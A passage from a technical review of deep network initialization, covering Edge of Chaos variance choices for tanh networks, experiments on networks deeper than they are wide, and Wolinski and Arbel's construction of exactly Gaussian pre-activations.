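For tanh, the Edge of Chaos is a line, and networks train better at some points on it than at others. Hayou and colleagues used the compression rate κ to derive a rule for choosing a point. κ is the constant in 1 − c ≈ 1/(κℓ), where c is the correlation between two inputs' pre-activations at layer ℓ. A smaller bias variance gives a smaller κ, so correlations approach 1 more slowly with depth, but it also makes the pre-activations very small. As a compromise, they proposed κL ≈ 1 for a network with L layers.

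They tested the rule by training tanh networks on MNIST with bias standard deviations σ_b from 0.02 to 1, in steps of 0.02. For depths of 30, 100 and 200 layers, the rule predicts that the best σ_b is 0.071, 0.030 and 0.022. The best values in the search were 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, each within one step of the prediction. This is a sharper test than the comparison with the ordered phase because the predicted values come from Gaussian averages, and no symmetry argument for tanh would give the same values.

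*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) also finds that tanh networks learn worse if they start too far along the line toward large variances, but it gives a different reason: large pre-activations lie in the flat parts of tanh, where gradients are small. Learning gets worse roughly beyond the point where the final post-activations are spread most evenly between −1 and 1. Because κ and the share of neurons in the flat parts increase together along the line, experiments on deep networks cannot distinguish the two explanations. The paper finds the same pattern in shallow networks, where correlations have few layers to settle, which suggests that the flat parts are at least one of the causes.

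### Networks deeper than they are wide

In the most demanding recent test, Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 with Gaussian initial weights on MNIST for two epochs. The networks had no normalization layers or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), so they depended heavily on their initialization. For each initialization rule and depth, Caesar used a pilot run to choose one of three learning rates, then trained 100 new networks at that rate.

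| Initialization | σ_w² and σ_b² at 96 layers | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers | Networks that reached 85% in training, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.33 and 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0 |
| LeCun | 1 and 0 | 94.4% | 71.3% | 10 |
| He | 2 and 0 | 93.9% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Edge of Chaos, infinite width | 1.24 and 0.002 | 95.1% | 89.3% | 88 |
| Edge of Chaos, corrected for width 64 | 1.31 and 0 | 95.2% | 90.3% | 91 |

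PyTorch's default initialization variance shrinks the pre-activations so quickly that the networks gave every image the same label. The initialization rule that He and colleagues derived for ReLU places a tanh network in the chaotic phase.

At 96 layers, accuracy at the two Edge of Chaos settings differs by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the finite-width correction had no measurable effect. The setting from infinite-width theory was already nearly right for networks with more layers than neurons per layer. According to Caesar's formula, the typical squared distance between nearby inputs shrinks by a factor of about six over 96 layers at the uncorrected setting, which is evidently too little to harm training.

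In a larger comparison of 1000 pairs of 32-layer networks, those with the correction trained faster, reaching 85 percent training accuracy in 158 steps instead of 166. The final accuracies differed by no more than 0.02 percentage points.

The gap between LeCun's rule and the other Edge of Chaos settings is harder to interpret, because LeCun's σ_w² = 1 with zero biases is the end point of the infinite-width line. The table therefore shows that χ₁ = 1 is not sufficient and that it matters where on the line a setting lies. The infinite-width theory gives the line and the compression rate κ. Caesar chose the point with κL ≈ 2 based on simulations, not a derivation, though this value is close to the one Hayou and colleagues proposed.

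The Edge of Chaos networks also had smaller first-layer weights than the others, so that the variance would start at q*. Caesar measured the effect of this difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothing, and tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. After two epochs, 96-layer networks reached 57.6 percent accuracy with LeCun's rule and 79.8 percent with the corrected Edge of Chaos setting. The corrected setting still reached 75.4 percent with first-layer weights of the usual size, so most of the advantage came from the variances of the hidden layers.

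A control experiment shrank the input instead of the first layer's weights, by the same factor. Both changes give every pre-activation the same distribution at initialization, but the networks trained differently. After four epochs at 96 layers, the networks with smaller weights reached a validation accuracy of 84.6 percent, and those with the smaller input reached 82.5 percent. Gradient descent changes small weights by a larger fraction of their size, so the first layer learned faster in the networks with smaller weights.

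Random fluctuations also matter at this depth, even though correcting the critical line for them did not change the accuracy. Caesar repeated the MNIST runs with orthogonal weight matrices, which follow the same infinite-width theory but have smaller fluctuations. At 96 layers, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 94.3 percent with σ_w² = 1, and from 89.3 to 95.5 percent at the infinite-width Edge of Chaos setting. The infinite-width theory therefore identified a good pair of variances but could not predict how well a network of width 64 would perform with them.

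At width 32 with 96 layers, the corrected setting no longer outperformed the infinite-width one. It gave 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the infinite-width setting and 31 percent for LeCun's rule.

Even at their critical variance, σ_w² = 2, ReLU networks with 96 layers and width 64 reached only 49 percent accuracy on MNIST after two epochs. Caesar then replaced ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.74, chosen to limit the compression of correlations, the networks reached 92.5 percent, excluding the 21 of 100 whose training diverged. Ordinary ReLU fails partly because it trains slowly. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy at this depth rose from 45 percent after two epochs to 72 percent after ten.

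### Constructing Gaussian pre-activations

Wolinski and Arbel asked whether a narrow network could have exactly Gaussian pre-activations. Suppose that the pre-activations X_1, …, X_n of one layer are independent standard Gaussian variables, and that there are no biases. They looked for a weight distribution and an activation function that make

Z = (1/√n) Σ_j W_j φ(X_j)

a standard Gaussian variable as well, at every width n. Here W_j is the weight before division by √n.

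The terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. If ψ is the characteristic function of one product Wφ(X), the characteristic function of Z is ψ(t/√n)ⁿ. Setting this equal to exp(−t²/2) and taking the nth root gives

ψ(t/√n) = exp(−t²/(2n)), or ψ(s) = exp(−s²/2).

Each product Wφ(X) must therefore itself be standard Gaussian. Under the central limit theorem, the terms can have almost any distribution, but their sum becomes Gaussian only as n grows.

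This requirement excludes Gaussian weights with ordinary activation functions. If W and φ(X) both have a positive, continuous density at zero, as with Gaussian weights and tanh, their product has an infinite density at zero, because it is close to zero whenever either factor is. A Gaussian density is finite there. ReLU fails because its output, and therefore the product, is exactly zero half the time.

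Wolinski and Arbel chose weights that are rarely close to zero. They could instead have used an activation function whose output is rarely close to zero, but the pre-activation X is often close to zero, so the function would need a vertical slope there, and very large slopes make training unstable.

The tails impose another condition. If the probability that |W| exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), and the corresponding exponent for |φ(X)| is θ′, then the exponent of the product satisfies

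1/θ + 1/θ′ = 1/2,

because a Gaussian tail has exponent 2. The weights must therefore have θ > 2, which means lighter tails than a Gaussian. The symmetric Weibull distribution, with P(|W| > t) = exp(−t^θ) and a random sign, meets both conditions.

Once θ is fixed, the requirement that WY be Gaussian determines the distribution of Y = φ(X). The activation function then maps each percentile of a standard Gaussian to the same percentile of Y, so φ_θ(x) = F_Y⁻¹(F(x)), where F and F_Y are the distribution functions of the standard Gaussian and of Y. Wolinski and Arbel found the exact calculation of F_Y numerically unstable, so they fitted a formula with four adjustable parameters instead.

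In the limit θ → 2, the answer has a closed form. If P(|W| > t) = exp(−t²) and the angle α is uniformly distributed, then √2 |W| cos α is exactly a standard Gaussian variable. Programs use the same fact, the Box–Muller method, to generate Gaussian random numbers. So Y must be distributed like √2 cos α, and percentile matching gives

φ(x) = √2 sin(π(F(x) − ½)).

This function resembles tanh, with slope √π at zero and limits of √2 and −√2. (Wolinski and Arbel give the limits as 1 and −1, but then Y could not have the variance of 1 that the construction requires.) At the other extreme, as θ → ∞, the weights become 1 or −1 and φ becomes the identity.

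### How Gaussian the result is

The fitted formula introduces a small error in the variance. In ten million draws, the standard deviation of a single product Wφ_θ(X) was 1.003 for θ = 2.05 but 0.978 for θ = 10. The 2 percent error at θ = 10 is harmless in one layer but can compound over many. If φ_θ were exactly linear, a factor of 0.978 per layer would reduce the variance to about 1 percent of its original value after 100 layers.

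When Wolinski and Arbel passed CIFAR-10 images through 100 layers, the distribution of the pre-activations drifted away from the standard Gaussian with depth, especially for large θ and narrow layers. Rescaling the pre-activations to variance 1 before the comparison removed the drift at widths of 100 and 1000, which suggests that much of it was an error in the variance rather than the shape. At width 10, the functions with θ = 2.05, 2.5 and 3 passed after this rescaling the same normality test that both tanh and ReLU had failed.

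The construction also assumes that the neurons feeding into a layer are independent. With a fixed input, this is true for the second layer but not for later ones, whose inputs share a random scale. The size of the error depends on θ. Near θ = 2, the flat ends of φ_θ remove most of the shared fluctuations, as they do for tanh. In this limit, the method used earlier for tanh gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.24/n, or 0.02 at width 10, compared with 5.1/n for the tanh network with Gaussian weights. Near the linear end, each layer passes on almost all the fluctuations it receives, so the error accumulates with depth. This fits the tests at width 10, where only the small values of θ passed.

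### Whether Gaussian pre-activations help training

Wolinski and Arbel trained fully connected networks of widths 3 and 10 on MNIST, with 3, 10 or 30 layers. At width 3, the loss generally fell faster and further with their activation functions than with tanh or ReLU. They ran each comparison with two random seeds, and the results for their functions were similar across seeds, except at θ = 2.05, while the results for tanh and ReLU differed.

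ReLU fails in such narrow networks because a layer with only negative pre-activations makes every later value zero, as in the earlier simulations at width 10. This is a simpler cause than the shape of the distribution. With three neurons per layer, 29 hidden layers and zero biases, a given input is reduced to zero in this way in about 98 percent of random initializations.

The differences within the family also count against Gaussianity as the cause of the improvement. The function with θ = 2.05 keeps the pre-activations closest to Gaussian, but narrow, deep networks that used it sometimes failed to train. Such networks did well with the θ = 10 function, even though it lets the pre-activations drift much further from the standard Gaussian. A likely alternative explanation is that nearly linear functions preserve gradients and the differences between inputs over many layers.

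The results were different for LeNet, an older image-recognition network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, several functions with small θ reached a training loss comparable to that of ReLU and tanh, but θ = 10 did worse. ReLU and tanh were more accurate on test images. Wolinski and Arbel attribute this gap to overfitting, which means that a network fits its training examples better than new ones. They note that they designed φ_θ only to preserve a distribution, whereas engineers adopted ReLU and tanh partly because these functions generalize well.

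The self-similar function from the counterexample about the variance map was not designed to produce Gaussian pre-activations, yet it was among the functions that matched ReLU and tanh in training loss. LeNet is also a weak test of Gaussianity. In the standard version, each pre-activation sums at least 75 products, and the network has only five layers, so its pre-activations are probably already close to Gaussian with tanh.

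In all these comparisons, the activation function and the weight distribution change together. Training φ_θ with Gaussian weights of the same variance, and tanh with Weibull weights, would show which of the two matters. In a wide network, φ_θ should have nearly the same pre-activation distribution with either kind of weight, so any difference in training would have to come from something other than that distribution.

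The networks are also small and, like Caesar's, have no normalization layers or skip connections, though networks in practical use often have both. Normalization resets the scale of the pre-activations throughout training, and skip connections give gradients a path around each layer, so the initialization probably matters less in such networks. Wolinski and Arbel conclude that a network with Gaussian pre-activations at initialization is likely, but not certain, to be trainable, and that its accuracy on new data is impossible to predict from this property.

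### Heavier-tailed priors in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its parameters, called the prior, and updates it using the training data. Like the random initialization in ordinary training, the prior describes the network before it has seen any data. Wolinski and Arbel cite experiments in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin et al., 2022) as evidence that pushing pre-activations toward a Gaussian gives worse results than pushing them toward a heavier-tailed distribution, such as the Laplace.

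The priors in those experiments, however, apply to the weights, not to the pre-activations. Fortuin and colleagues first found that, after ordinary training, the weights of fully connected networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and neighbouring weights in convolutional networks were correlated. Priors with these features improved predictions on several image datasets.

Pre-activations in a wide network can be close to Gaussian even when the prior on the weights is heavy-tailed. Laplace weights, for example, have finite variance, so the limit theorems still give a Gaussian. In the earlier ReLU example with one hidden layer, replacing Gaussian output weights with Laplace weights of the same variance raises the excess kurtosis of the output from 15/n to 33/n, or from 0.15 to 0.33 at width 100. The improvement in prediction may come from the weights themselves, since a heavy-tailed prior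 makes it easier for a neuron to depend strongly on a few inputs and weakly on the rest.
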